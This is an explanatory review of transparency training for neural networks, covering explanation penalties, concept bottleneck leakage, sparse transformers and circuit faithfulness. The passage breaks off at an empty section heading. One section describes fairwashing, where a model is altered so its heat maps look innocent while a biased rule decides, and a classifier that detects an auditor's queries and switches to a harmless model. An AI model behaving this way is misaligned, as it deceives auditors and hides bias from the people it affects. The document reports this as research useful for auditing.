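# Does Training for Transparency Improve Generalisation or Only Produce Surface Legibility?

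## What does it mean to train a model for transparency, and what would count as success?

Transparency training is any training whose objective, data or architecture is meant to make an AI model's workings easier to understand, or easier to direct using what people know of them. Most work on understanding AI models tries to reconstruct what a finished model does, whereas transparency training changes the model itself as it is being trained. Developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, and this gap is the motive for transparency training.

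People who propose these methods often hope to see what the model computes, and expect that a model they can see into will also behave better on problems it wasn't trained on. Training can achieve one of these goals without the other, or it can achieve neither and only make the model look clearer.

### The parts of a model

A neural network takes in a photograph or a sentence as numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, combines them and passes the results to the next layer. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one input. The last layer gives the output, such as a label or the next word of a text.

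Training adjusts a model's weights in small, repeated steps to lower the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of data. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. An ordinary loss does not distinguish between two ways of reaching the same answer. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this that two internal features that lower the loss equally well are equally good as far as training goes.

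One tool researchers use to read activations is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a concept in them, such as whether a photograph contains water. A simpler tool is a concept direction, which is the average activation of many inputs that have the concept minus the average of inputs that lack it. The position of a new activation along this direction gives a rough score for the concept. The direction that detects a concept best may differ from the one along which activations move when the concept changes, and on their bird task Fel and colleagues got better results from training with the difference of averages than with the probes they tried.

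A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features without being given a list of concepts in advance. It approximates each activation as a sum of a few of these features, and its loss penalises both poor reconstruction and the use of too many features. People then label a feature by inspecting the inputs that activate it most. Barez and colleagues caution that many of the features may be illusory, or may play no part in causing the output.

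### Where the training acts

Transparency methods fall into four families according to what they act on.

Some training methods act on a classifier's explanations. For an image classifier, the explanation is often a heat map of the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. An explanation penalty raises the loss when the map highlights the wrong pixels.

Other methods constrain the network's structure, for example by cutting most of its connections or forcing every decision through a layer of named concepts. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes a network of this kind, in which a penalty pushes internal values towards 0 or 1 so that each unit is clearly on or off.

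A third family acts on what a language model writes, either its reasoning on the way to an answer or its description of itself. The last family acts on the concepts a model represents internally. Fel and colleagues distinguish expressing a concept from relying on it. A model expresses a concept when the concept is present in its outputs or activations, and relies on it when changing the concept would change the answer. For example, a bird classifier that doesn't rely on the background gives the same label when only the background changes. The distinction matters for safety because a model has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it.

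Many of these methods share one formula:

total loss = task loss + λ × violation

The violation is whatever the designers can measure, such as how strongly a heatmap highlights the wrong pixels or a probe's score for a forbidden concept, and λ sets how much weight it gets relative to the task. The main difficulty with this formula is that training can lower the measured violation without making the model's real workings clearer.

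### Three results, and 200 birds

Generalisation is how a model behaves on inputs or tasks it was not trained on, especially ones of a different kind. A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the training data and the data the model later receives. Legibility is how easily a person or a weaker model can follow and check what a model writes or shows. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation identifies what determined the output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) similarly distinguished faithful explanations from merely plausible ones. They considered it dangerous to confuse the two, because a judge who trusts a convincing but false account of a model's prediction may be worse off than one who has no account.

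Transparency training can therefore yield better generalisation, or faithful transparency without better generalisation, or surface legibility, which is legibility without faithfulness.

Suppose 200 photographs of birds are each labelled "waterbird" or "landbird". In 190 of them, the background matches the label, with water behind waterbirds and land behind landbirds. A model that uses only the background scores 95%. Swapping the backgrounds in those 190, so that all 200 contradict their labels, drops its score to 0%. A model that identifies every bird correctly from the bird itself scores 100% on both sets. A heat map for either model could highlight the bird or the background, so there are four possible combinations.

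| What decides | What the heat map highlights | Original photographs | Every background against its label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Background | 95% | 0% | Faithful, generalises badly |
| Background | Bird | 95% | 0% | Surface legibility |
| Bird | Bird | 100% | 100% | Faithful, generalises well |
| Bird | Scattered specks | 100% | 100% | Generalises well, explains nothing |

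People tend to forget the top row. An honest account of a bad rule doesn't improve the rule. The account is still useful because it lets someone find the fault and then, as a further step, fix it.

The other rows come from real experiments. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset, which has the same design as the example: 95% of the training birds of each kind stand on the matching background. Ordinary training gave 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. They then trained for the worst combination instead of the average, while limiting how closely the network could fit its training data, and accuracy on that combination rose to between 84.6% and 86.0%. This method did not require looking inside the network, though it did need a background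 label for each training photograph. Transparency methods said to improve generalisation ought to be compared with simple remedies like this one.

Such a remedy needs counterexamples, and some datasets have none. Fel and colleagues made a version of Waterbirds in which the background agrees with the label in every training photograph. Ordinary training reached 51.6% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. Last-layer penalties for relying on the background direction raised this to between 93% and 97.7%, so knowledge of the model's internals did improve generalisation here. But the researchers computed that direction from 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, which gave the method counterexamples that the training data lacked.

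*Pando* (2026) shows that an accurate language model can still give false reasons for its decisions. The study trained small models to make yes-or-no decisions by known rules, some with short written reasons that were true to the rule and others with false ones. It kept only models above 95% accuracy in validation, so the set includes accurate models of both kinds.

### How the heat map can highlight the bird while the background decides

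One line of algebra is enough to produce the case in the second row of the table, though it may look contrived. The input number b is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background, and the model answers "waterbird" whenever its score is positive. At the start, the score is b. A gradient heat map shows how much a small change in each input number would change the score, so all the heat is on the background.

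Now choose two numbers p and q inside the bird's outline that happen to be equal in every real photograph, and change the score to

b + 1000 × (p − q).

Since p − q is zero for every photograph, the score is still b. All 200 decisions stay the same, and so do the 95% and the 0%. But the sensitivities are now 1 for the background, 1000 for p and −1000 for q, so the heat map highlights the bird.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this and gives a loan example with the same structure. A bank's model weighs gender at 0.9 and income at 0.1. The bank adds a third input, taxes paid, which always equals 0.4 times income, and adds 1000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score. Every applicant gets the same decision as before, but the weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1000 for taxes. The proof assumes,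 as researchers widely believe, that real data fill only a thin slice of all possible inputs. Training determines the model's behaviour along the slice, but gradient heat maps mostly measure slopes that lead off it, which can take any value. To fix this, the paper proposes counting only the slopes along the slice, which removes the p and q terms entirely in the bird example.

Anders and colleagues manipulated real networks by training them on a loss with two parts, one that kept the outputs unchanged and one that pulled the heat map towards a chosen picture. An explanation penalty has the same form. Its designers hope that the decision will change with the heat map, but the loss alone does not ensure this.

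Such manipulation is still a problem. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, ranks it among the field's most significant findings and describes a biased classifier that detects an auditor's queries and switches to a harmless model for them. Surface legibility can also arise without bad intent. Jacovi and Goldberg point to systems in which a separate component learns to write explanations from human examples. Training rewards that component for sounding like a person, regardless of what the classifier computes.

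### Three tests

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with the explanation does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. They also think that designers' claims that a network is inherently interpretable need to be verified.

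The bird example suggests better checks, such as testing the model under distribution shift by changing the backgrounds so that each suggests the wrong label, then counting the errors. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on why a science of AI must study training, extend this from models to explanations. An explanation checked only on the data that produced it can be compelling and still reflect a quirk of those data. They note that heat maps and sparse autoencoders both give plausible results on untrained networks. If an interpretation identifies a real mechanism, they argue, it should predict what the model does when an experimenter keeps that mechanism intact and breaks the competing shortcuts. On the original 200 photographs, the explanations "it uses the bird" and "it uses the background" predict different answers in only ten cases, but they differ in all 200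 when the backgrounds suggest the wrong labels. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, likewise require interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

A shift exposes only the shortcuts that it breaks. If the waterbirds had all been photographed in brighter light, and they stayed bright when someone replaced the background, a model that used brightness would still pass. A good score also doesn't establish whether any explanation is true, as the bottom row of the table shows.

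To test whether an explanation is faithful, we can change what supposedly drives the decision and see whether the decision and the explanation change with it. The heat map for the doctored model fails this test, because replacing the bird has no effect, while replacing the background flips the answer but leaves the heat map on the bird. The test can mislead if the edit is badly chosen. Someone who altered p and left q alone would change the score enormously and conclude that the heat map was right, but the edited image would be one that no camera produces. The test can also miss a cause if the bird and the background are each enough for the answer, because changing only one then has no effect. Jacovi and Goldberg add that every explanation simplifies and so must fail somewhere. They therefore find it more useful to ask how faithful a method is, and on which inputs, than to wait for a perfect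 one.

The remaining test is agreement with an independent reader, a probe, explanation method or person that played no part in the training. (A person qualifies by predicting what the model will do, which is a different job from rating its explanations.) Independence matters because training has worked directly on whatever tool supplied the penalty. Fel and colleagues set out five levels of monitoring that depart step by step from the original tool:

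1. reuse the original probe's direction;
2. fit a new linear probe at the same layer;
3. fit a more flexible, nonlinear probe there;
4. try another layer;
5. use a different model to judge the input or output.

Results can differ sharply between levels. In one experiment, researchers applied an existing erasure method to the background concept at a middle layer, then measured how well the concept could still be detected, with 0.5 being chance and 1.0 perfect. The concept seemed to be gone when tested with the original direction (0.44) or a new linear probe (0.59), but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear detection worked again.

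An interpretability tool's failure to find a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent. A positive result is also limited evidence, since a probe can detect information that the model represents but never uses. A second model that judges only the first model's inputs and outputs can't show what is readable inside it. How well interpretability tools work also depends on details of training that have no visible effect on behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports experiments on models deliberately given a known quirk. When the strength of the quirk was held equal, changing the training objective or the process that generated the training data substantially changed how well the tools could uncover it. If a single model becomes easier to read after transparency training, the cause may be an incidental choice of data, and comparison runs are needed to find out.

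## Does correcting a classifier's explanations make it right for the right reasons?

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed penalising a model's wrong explanations in the hope that its behaviour would follow the corrected ones. One motivating case was a hospital model that had learned to associate asthma with a lower chance of readmission among pneumonia patients. Asthma puts these patients at greater risk, but the asthmatic patients in the data had received better care from the start. Most of the experiments that tested this hope date from 2017 to 2022 and used networks that are very small by current standards, so they are best read as the history of the idea.

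### A penalty on the gradient

For each training example, a person marks the input numbers that should not matter. The marks form a table A, in which A_nd is 1 if input d is irrelevant in example n and 0 otherwise. Ross and colleagues then minimise

loss = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

The first term is the ordinary loss. y_nk is 1 if k is the correct class for example n and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_nk is the probability the network gives to class k, so the term is small when the correct classes get high probabilities. The second term is new, and its derivative measures how much the log-probabilities, summed over the classes, would change if input d changed slightly. Multiplying by A_nd keeps only the inputs a person has marked, and squaring penalises both positive and negative slopes. The third term keeps the network's weights θ small, which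 is standard practice.

The penalty shrinks slopes on irrelevant inputs but doesn't enlarge slopes on relevant ones. Even an important input can have a small slope when the network is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large the slope should be. Choosing λ₁ is also difficult. Researchers usually try several values and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-out data, but those data often contain the same misleading pattern as the training data. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size. If λ₁ is much larger than that, the network does no better than guessing.

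Their clearest experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, on which their network scored 98% in training and 96% on test images. They then put a 4-by-4 grey square in a random corner of every image. In the training images, the shade of the square was 255 − 25 × the digit, so the network could identify the digit from the square alone. In the test images, the shade was random. Training accuracy rose to 99.6%, but test accuracy fell to 55%. When they marked the squares as irrelevant and retrained the network with the penalty, test accuracy returned to its level on the original digits.

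As with the doctored heat map in the bird example, the formula did not guarantee that the network would stop using the square. A network whose response to the square was flat at each of the ten training shades and rose between them would incur no penalty, yet could still use the square for every decision. Only the test images with random shades showed that the trained network had mostly stopped using it.

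Someone also had to know that the square was misleading. For cases where nobody does, Ross and colleagues suggest training a series of models, each avoiding the inputs that the earlier ones were most sensitive to. An expert then chooses among them. On the decoy digits, one repetition was enough to recover normal accuracy, but by the last repetition some models had begun using the squares again.

They also mention that marking *every* input as irrelevant can improve generalisation by itself, a result that goes back to 1992. This makes the network's output change more gradually as its inputs change, and such networks often do better on new data. So when an explanation penalty helps, the improvement may come from the person's marks, or almost any penalty of that kind might have produced it. Training the network with incorrect marks would test which explanation is right.

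### The random-cue control

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, did this for visual question answering, in which a system answers questions about an image. Such systems often ignore the image. If the answer to most training questions that begin "What sport" is "tennis", a system can do well by answering "tennis". The VQA-CPv2 dataset penalises this shortcut because its answer frequencies differ between training and testing.

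Two earlier methods, HINT and SCR, try to make the answer depend on the right part of the picture. Both use gradients to measure how sensitive an answer is to each image region. HINT penalises the network when the ranking of regions by sensitivity differs from a ranking based on where people looked. SCR penalises it when a correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one. Shrestha and colleagues retrained both with three kinds of useless cue: inverted human importance scores, fixed random scores, and random scores redrawn on every pass through the data. The table gives accuracy on VQA-CPv2 in per cent, averaged over five runs.

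| Cues | HINT, test | SCR, test | HINT, training | SCR, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 73.9 | 75.9 |
| Inverted | 48.0 | 49.2 | 71.2 | 75.7 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1 | 49.2 | 71.9 | 69.6 |

Training with useless cues produced the full gain. Differences between the kinds of cue were not statistically significant, and on about 90% of questions, models trained with human cues and models trained with useless cues were either both right or both wrong.

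If the improvement had come from looking in the right place, training the network to look in the wrong place should have removed it. All four trained conditions add a second demand that interferes with fitting the training answers, and the two right-hand columns show that training accuracy fell by 8 to 14 points. This is regularisation, which means anything that stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. A network that fits the training answers less closely also learns less about how often each answer occurs, which helps on a test set where those frequencies mislead and should hurt where they still hold. On VQAv2, where the answer frequencies stay the same, accuracy did fall, from 64.4% to 61.3% with human cues.

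Shrestha and colleagues then tested whether interference alone would be enough. They added a loss that pushes the score of every answer, right or wrong, towards zero. This loss uses no cues and no gradients of the image. Test accuracy on VQA-CPv2 was between 48.2% and 48.9%, even when they applied the loss to only 1% of the data.

The human cues had some effect on which regions influenced the networks' answers. The most influential region was among the three most relevant for 29.76% of HINT's correct answers and 19.78% of SCR's, and the versions trained on useless cues did worse. So the explanations had improved slightly, but this did not cause the accuracy gain.

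A reasonable objection is that the cues were poor. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that researchers had trained and tested these methods on many questions for which the relevant visual information was missing from the network's input. In GQA, another question-answering dataset, the usual practice of matching objects by position marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, while matching them by content marked 2.6, so more than half of the objects marked by position were irrelevant. Better cues might well do more than the ones HINT and SCR had. But the original explanation of the gains still fails, because random cues produced gains of the same size.

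The decoy digits still look like a real success for the penalty, probably because Ross and colleagues marked the pixels that gave the answer away. In visual question answering, the shortcut is in the wording of the question, but the cues mark regions of the image, so the penalty doesn't act on the shortcut directly.

### Highlighted words and unfamiliar text

The same idea has been applied to text. People highlight the words that justify a label, and a penalty pulls the classifier's importance scores for words towards the highlights. In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) tested whether this helps under distribution shift. They trained BigBird-Base, a language model, to tell positive from negative reviews on short film reviews, then tested it on long film reviews and on reviews of products and restaurants. They trained a second classifier to judge whether one sentence follows from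 another, and tested it on a different dataset for the same task. They tried three ways of computing the importance scores and six ways of measuring their mismatch with the highlights.

None of the 18 combinations significantly improved performance on familiar data, but many did better than ordinary training on unfamiliar data. With gradient-based scores and the mean absolute difference as the measure of mismatch, accuracy rose from 89.83% to 95.50% on long film reviews, from 92.07% to 94.55% on restaurants and from 90.72% to 92.02% on products. The best result on the sentence task came from a looser penalty that only requires highlighted words to outrank the others. It raised F1, a score that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, from 46.15 to 55.26.

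These gains depend heavily on the choice of penalty and explainer. The looser penalty that worked best on the sentence task lowered accuracy on long film reviews to 84.50%, and one combination that used a learned explainer lowered it to 74.67%. Results also varied a lot between runs. Joshi and colleagues trained each model three times, and on long film reviews the accuracy of ordinary training had a standard deviation of 6.79 points, more than the 5.67-point gain.

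Another of their tests used small edits that change a text's meaning, and counted how often a model classified the original and all its edited versions correctly. The absolute-difference penalty raised this rate from 73.90% to 81.48% for film reviews, but only from 16.84% to 17.48% on the sentence task. On that task, the classifier had therefore become more accurate on unfamiliar sentences without becoming much more consistent when small edits changed their meaning.

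When Joshi and colleagues replaced the highlights on individual reviews with a general list of sentiment words, accuracy on long film reviews was 95.83%, as good as with individual highlights. This suggests that the network wasn't learning much from the particular reasons people gave for particular reviews. But a word list still carries real knowledge about which words matter, so it is far from a random cue, and the main experiments had no condition with random highlights. They also did not test whether the classifier's explanations had become more faithful. The paper provides good evidence that the penalty can help on unfamiliar text, but little evidence about why it helps.

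Highlighting may still be a quick way to get the improvement. With 1,000 labelled reviews as the starting point, half an hour of highlighting helped on average about as much as 24 hours of labelling new reviews. With larger time budgets, the new labels helped more. Joshi and colleagues suspect that the new labels did badly at first because different people had supplied them.

### Concepts before the label

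Heat maps and highlights describe a network from outside. A concept bottleneck model changes the route to the answer instead. It has to predict a list of concepts chosen by people, and then predict the label from those concepts alone:

image x → concept scores ĉ = g(x) → label ŷ = f(ĉ)

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for deep networks. They showed that one can convert an ordinary network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept. They compared three ways of training the two halves:

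- *independent*, in which f learns from the true concept values that people supplied;
- *sequential*, in which g learns first and f then learns from g's scores;
- *joint*, in which both halves learn at once, with the task loss plus λ times the error on the concepts.

One task was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs. The other was to identify 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. On the X-rays, the joint model had a typical error of 0.418 on a scale from 0 to 3, slightly better than the ordinary network's 0.441. It misidentified 19.9% of the birds, while the ordinary network misidentified 17.5%.

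This design is attractive because a person can intervene. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can overwrite that score, and the grade changes accordingly. In a simulation, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Such corrections also test whether the explanations are faithful, and some models fail. In a joint model that gave the concepts too little weight, entering the correct values made the grades slightly worse.

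Koh and colleagues also tested the models under distribution shift. They cut the birds out of their photographs and, for training, pasted each species onto its own type of background, so all the robins might appear against the sky, for example. At test time they reshuffled which background went with which species. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the bottleneck models misidentified between 48.2% and 49.6%. They attribute the difference to the fact that many species share an attribute, so "black wing" appears against many backgrounds in training and the network is less likely to associate it with any one of them.

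They add that they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to have this effect. Some of the 14-point gain may come from extra labels rather than the bottleneck, because the bottleneck models learned from 112 labels per bird that the ordinary network did not have. A network that learned the same labels as a side task, with no bottleneck, made the fewest errors on the original photographs (16.2%), but the background-shift results do not include it.

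### Leakage

A bottleneck explains a decision only if its concept scores contain no information beyond the concepts themselves. They usually do contain more, which researchers call leakage. For example, scores of 0.02 and 0.001 both mean "no", but the second half of the network can use the difference between them.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested a bottleneck model with concepts that should have been useless for its task. The model had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no", and a model given only those values could do no better than chance. The bottleneck model got 69% right. They had trained it sequentially, so the concept half had learned nothing about odd and even.

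The scores carry extra information because a classifier's score for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and everything else, and a 1 and a 6 lie at different distances. In this experiment the scores largely preserved the order of the images along the direction in which they vary most, and position along that direction alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy. Mahinpei and colleagues also defined 100 meaningless "concepts" by cutting the space of images at random, and the scores for these predicted odd or even with 92.39% accuracy.

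Leakage can also make up for a concept that people forgot to include. In another experiment, the label was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only the first two. Those two settle the label when they agree, but half the time they disagree and the label depends on the third. A model that uses only the two concepts can therefore get at most 75% right, and a network given their true values got 75%. The jointly trained bottleneck exceeded 90% because it had encoded information about the third number in the scores for the first two. A person reading those scores would not be able to tell that a third concept had settled half the cases.

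The same thing happens with the knee X-rays. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models with a single concept at a time. Predicting the grade from the true value of that concept gave an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Joint models with one concept had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten. A single unit could therefore carry most of the joint model's information about the grade, regardless of which concept the unit was named after.

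Margeloiu and colleagues also drew heat maps for individual concepts, and the one for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird. They concede that heat maps may be a poor tool for this. But the labels may be part of the cause, because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes. A network can therefore get the wing pattern right by recognising the species from any part of the bird.

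Independent training blocks the main route, since a second half trained only on true yes-or-no values cannot learn to use the difference between 0.02 and 0.001. Margeloiu and colleagues think it may be the only version that does what its designers intended. But it is less accurate than joint training, with an error rate of 24.0% on the bird task compared with 19.9%. Another remedy is to round every score to yes or no. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding brought accuracy back to about 50% on tasks whose concepts were uninformative by design. Rounding is only a partial remedy when there are many concepts, since Mahinpei and colleagues still got 78.27% accuracy from 100 random concepts after reducing them to yes or no.

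Koh and colleagues needed people to label the concepts in the training data. Many newer bottleneck models avoid much of this labour by taking their concepts from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. *CHOQOLATE* (2026), which arranges such concepts into a hierarchy during training, describes CLIP as the predominant choice. However, a concept score then depends on CLIP's association between a phrase and an image, which someone would have to check separately.

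Leakage remains unsolved, and *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) calls it the most fundamental drawback of training on labelled concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes it to the training objective, which requires each unit to hold enough information to predict its concept but lets the unit hold other information too. The paper proposes also requiring that the concept be enough to predict the unit's value. If knowing "bone spur: yes" tells you the unit's value, the unit can't hold additional information about the rest of the knee.

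*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defends leakage, and Mahinpei and colleagues had already found one use for it. If a model does much better with the raw scores than with yes-or-no values, its list of concepts is probably missing something important, and an expert can look for it.

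## Does a network built to be simple inside give real understanding, and what does it cost?

A concept bottleneck makes one layer readable by giving each unit a concept that people chose in advance. Researchers have also tried to make whole networks simple without choosing the concepts, by cutting most of the connections, allowing only a few units to be active at once, or rewarding each unit for responding to one kind of input. All of these methods train on a measure of simplicity, and a 2020 experiment shows that a measure that seems natural can be a poor one.

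### Units that respond to a single class

People often explain an image classifier by pointing to units that respond to one class, such as a unit that is active for dogs and little else. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need such units. They scored each unit by

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average on all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. They then subtracted α times the network's average selectivity from the ordinary loss, so that a positive α trains for selective units and a negative α trains against them.

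With α at zero, a standard image network reached 51.57% accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. Training against selectivity until average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy to 53.60%, and even at 0.12 the network was as accurate as with α at zero. Training for selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, down to about 25% at a high setting. On CIFAR10, an easier dataset, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only 2 percentage points.

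The penalty might just have moved the class information from single units to combinations of units. To check, the researchers searched for the most selective combinations, and found that even these became less selective as the penalty grew stronger.

Selectivity had been popular because it is easy to compute and makes units easy to name. But a unit that responds to fur or to wheels is informative about many classes and gets a low score, so training for high scores discourages a kind of unit that people could also understand. The experiment shows that a score people associate with meaningful units can rise while the network becomes less accurate. It didn't measure understanding, so it doesn't show that the less selective networks were any harder to understand.

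### Cutting most of the connections

More recent work constrains the connections between neurons. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to predict Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each layer to zero, and they gradually reduced the fraction they kept. In their sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. An ordinary "dense" network spreads a concept over many neurons, each of which is also used for unrelated computations. A neuron with only a few connections can't be used for as many, so the researchers expected the sparse networks to keep different computations separate.

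They tested this on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task they looked for a circuit, a small set of nodes and connections that can do the task by itself. A node is a single neuron or a channel through which parts of the network exchange information. They searched by pruning, which means they attached an on-off switch to every node and trained only the switches, to keep errors on the task low with as few nodes as possible. A node that is off is fixed at its average activation, so it carries no information about the current input.

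Sparse networks had circuits roughly 16 times smaller than those of dense networks that predicted code about equally well overall. A circuit may be enough to do a task even if the whole network doesn't rely on it. So Gao and colleagues also froze the few nodes in the circuit and left everything else running, and performance on the task dropped severely.

### How one network closes a quotation mark

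A Python string can open with a single or a double quotation mark and must close with the same one. The circuit for matching the closing mark to the opening one has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Near the input, one neuron activates at an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

The last part of the circuit is an attention head, a component that copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Each earlier position has a key and a value, the current position has a query, and the head mostly copies the values whose keys best match the query. In this circuit the query is constant and the key indicates whether there is a quotation mark at that position, so the head copies almost entirely from the opening mark. The copied value indicates whether that mark is single or double, which determines the closing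 mark.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and compares the average with a threshold. This suggests two ways to make the network fail. If each open bracket counts as 1, two of them average 0.2 among 10 tokens (words or pieces of code) but only 0.02 among 100, so the network should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment should raise the average and make it mistake a flat list for a nested one. Gao and colleagues tried both and got both errors, and in the long lists the failures tracked the signal that the circuit uses for depth. This is the kind of evidence that Biderman and colleagues ask for, since the explanation predicted behaviour on inputs that weren't used to produce it.

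The researchers chose these cases because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's work. The bracket circuit's channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could have traced the circuit without knowing the task beforehand.

### What the simplicity costs

Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense ones of comparable ability. If the total number of weights is fixed, making a network sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still list both problems in their 2026 survey. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and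 weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls interpretable pretraining "a downside of our approach" and says his team accepts it because the circuits are so clean.

Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse networks to match the most capable models, so they also tried using one to explain an existing dense network. They left the dense network unchanged and trained a sparse one to match it, along with bridges, which are simple maps at each layer that translate dense activations into sparse ones and back. During training, they also ran hybrids of the two networks and penalised any difference between the hybrids' predictions and the dense network's. A researcher can then change one readable node in the sparse network and use a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense one. In one test, changing the node for quotation mark type to "single" made the dense network much more likely to close a double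 quotation mark with a single one. A second edit, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These two edits to one small dense network are only a first indication that bridges work.

Limiting activations seems to require a smaller sacrifice than limiting weights. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a small network on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main block be active at a time. To measure readability, it had a language model describe a neuron from the texts that activated it most, then use the description to guess which new texts would activate it. The guesses were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse network and 60.5% for a dense network that predicted stories equally well with only an eighth as many neurons (chance is 50%). A dense network with the same number of neurons as the sparse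 one scored 66.7%, so most of the gain came from the limit rather than the extra neurons. Nobody has shown that this holds for models much larger than these five-layer ones.

### When a small circuit misdescribes the network

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on simple English stories. Sparse networks again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. But pruning also found circuits for a nonsense task that the network had no reason to have learned, which was to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95% accuracy, while the real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

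This can happen because pruning trains the switches that turn nodes off, and these switches can learn a task that the network never did. One commenter on Drori's post explains that many nodes push the output in opposite directions, so removing the right selection of them can produce almost any result.

Drori also found circuits that were misleading about how the whole network handles new inputs. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged ...", the right continuation is "him", matching the first name. Drori pruned only on sentences with one male and one female name, where choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name works just as well. That rule fails when both names have the same gender, but the whole network was right on 81% of such sentences, so it can't have been relying on the rule. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced a circuit that was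 wrong on nearly all of them.

Drori blames the pruning, not the sparse training. Drori's version of the pruning froze nodes at zero instead of at their average, which gives smaller circuits and, Drori now suspects, less faithful ones. The original circuits may therefore be more faithful, and hand-made edits also support the quotation-mark circuit. But the 16-fold figure measures the size of pruned circuits, and small size alone is weak evidence that a circuit is real.

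Comparisons between circuits also depend on the method used. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse networks to predict steps in formal proofs and asked whether their circuits overlapped. The overlap was low, and sometimes close to chance, when they compared connections. It was high when they compared attention heads, but only if a fixed rule settled ties between equally scored heads, and it fell sharply when they settled ties at random. This matters for whether sparse networks can stand in for dense ones, because a researcher could report high or low overlap from the same two networks.

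### One weight at a time

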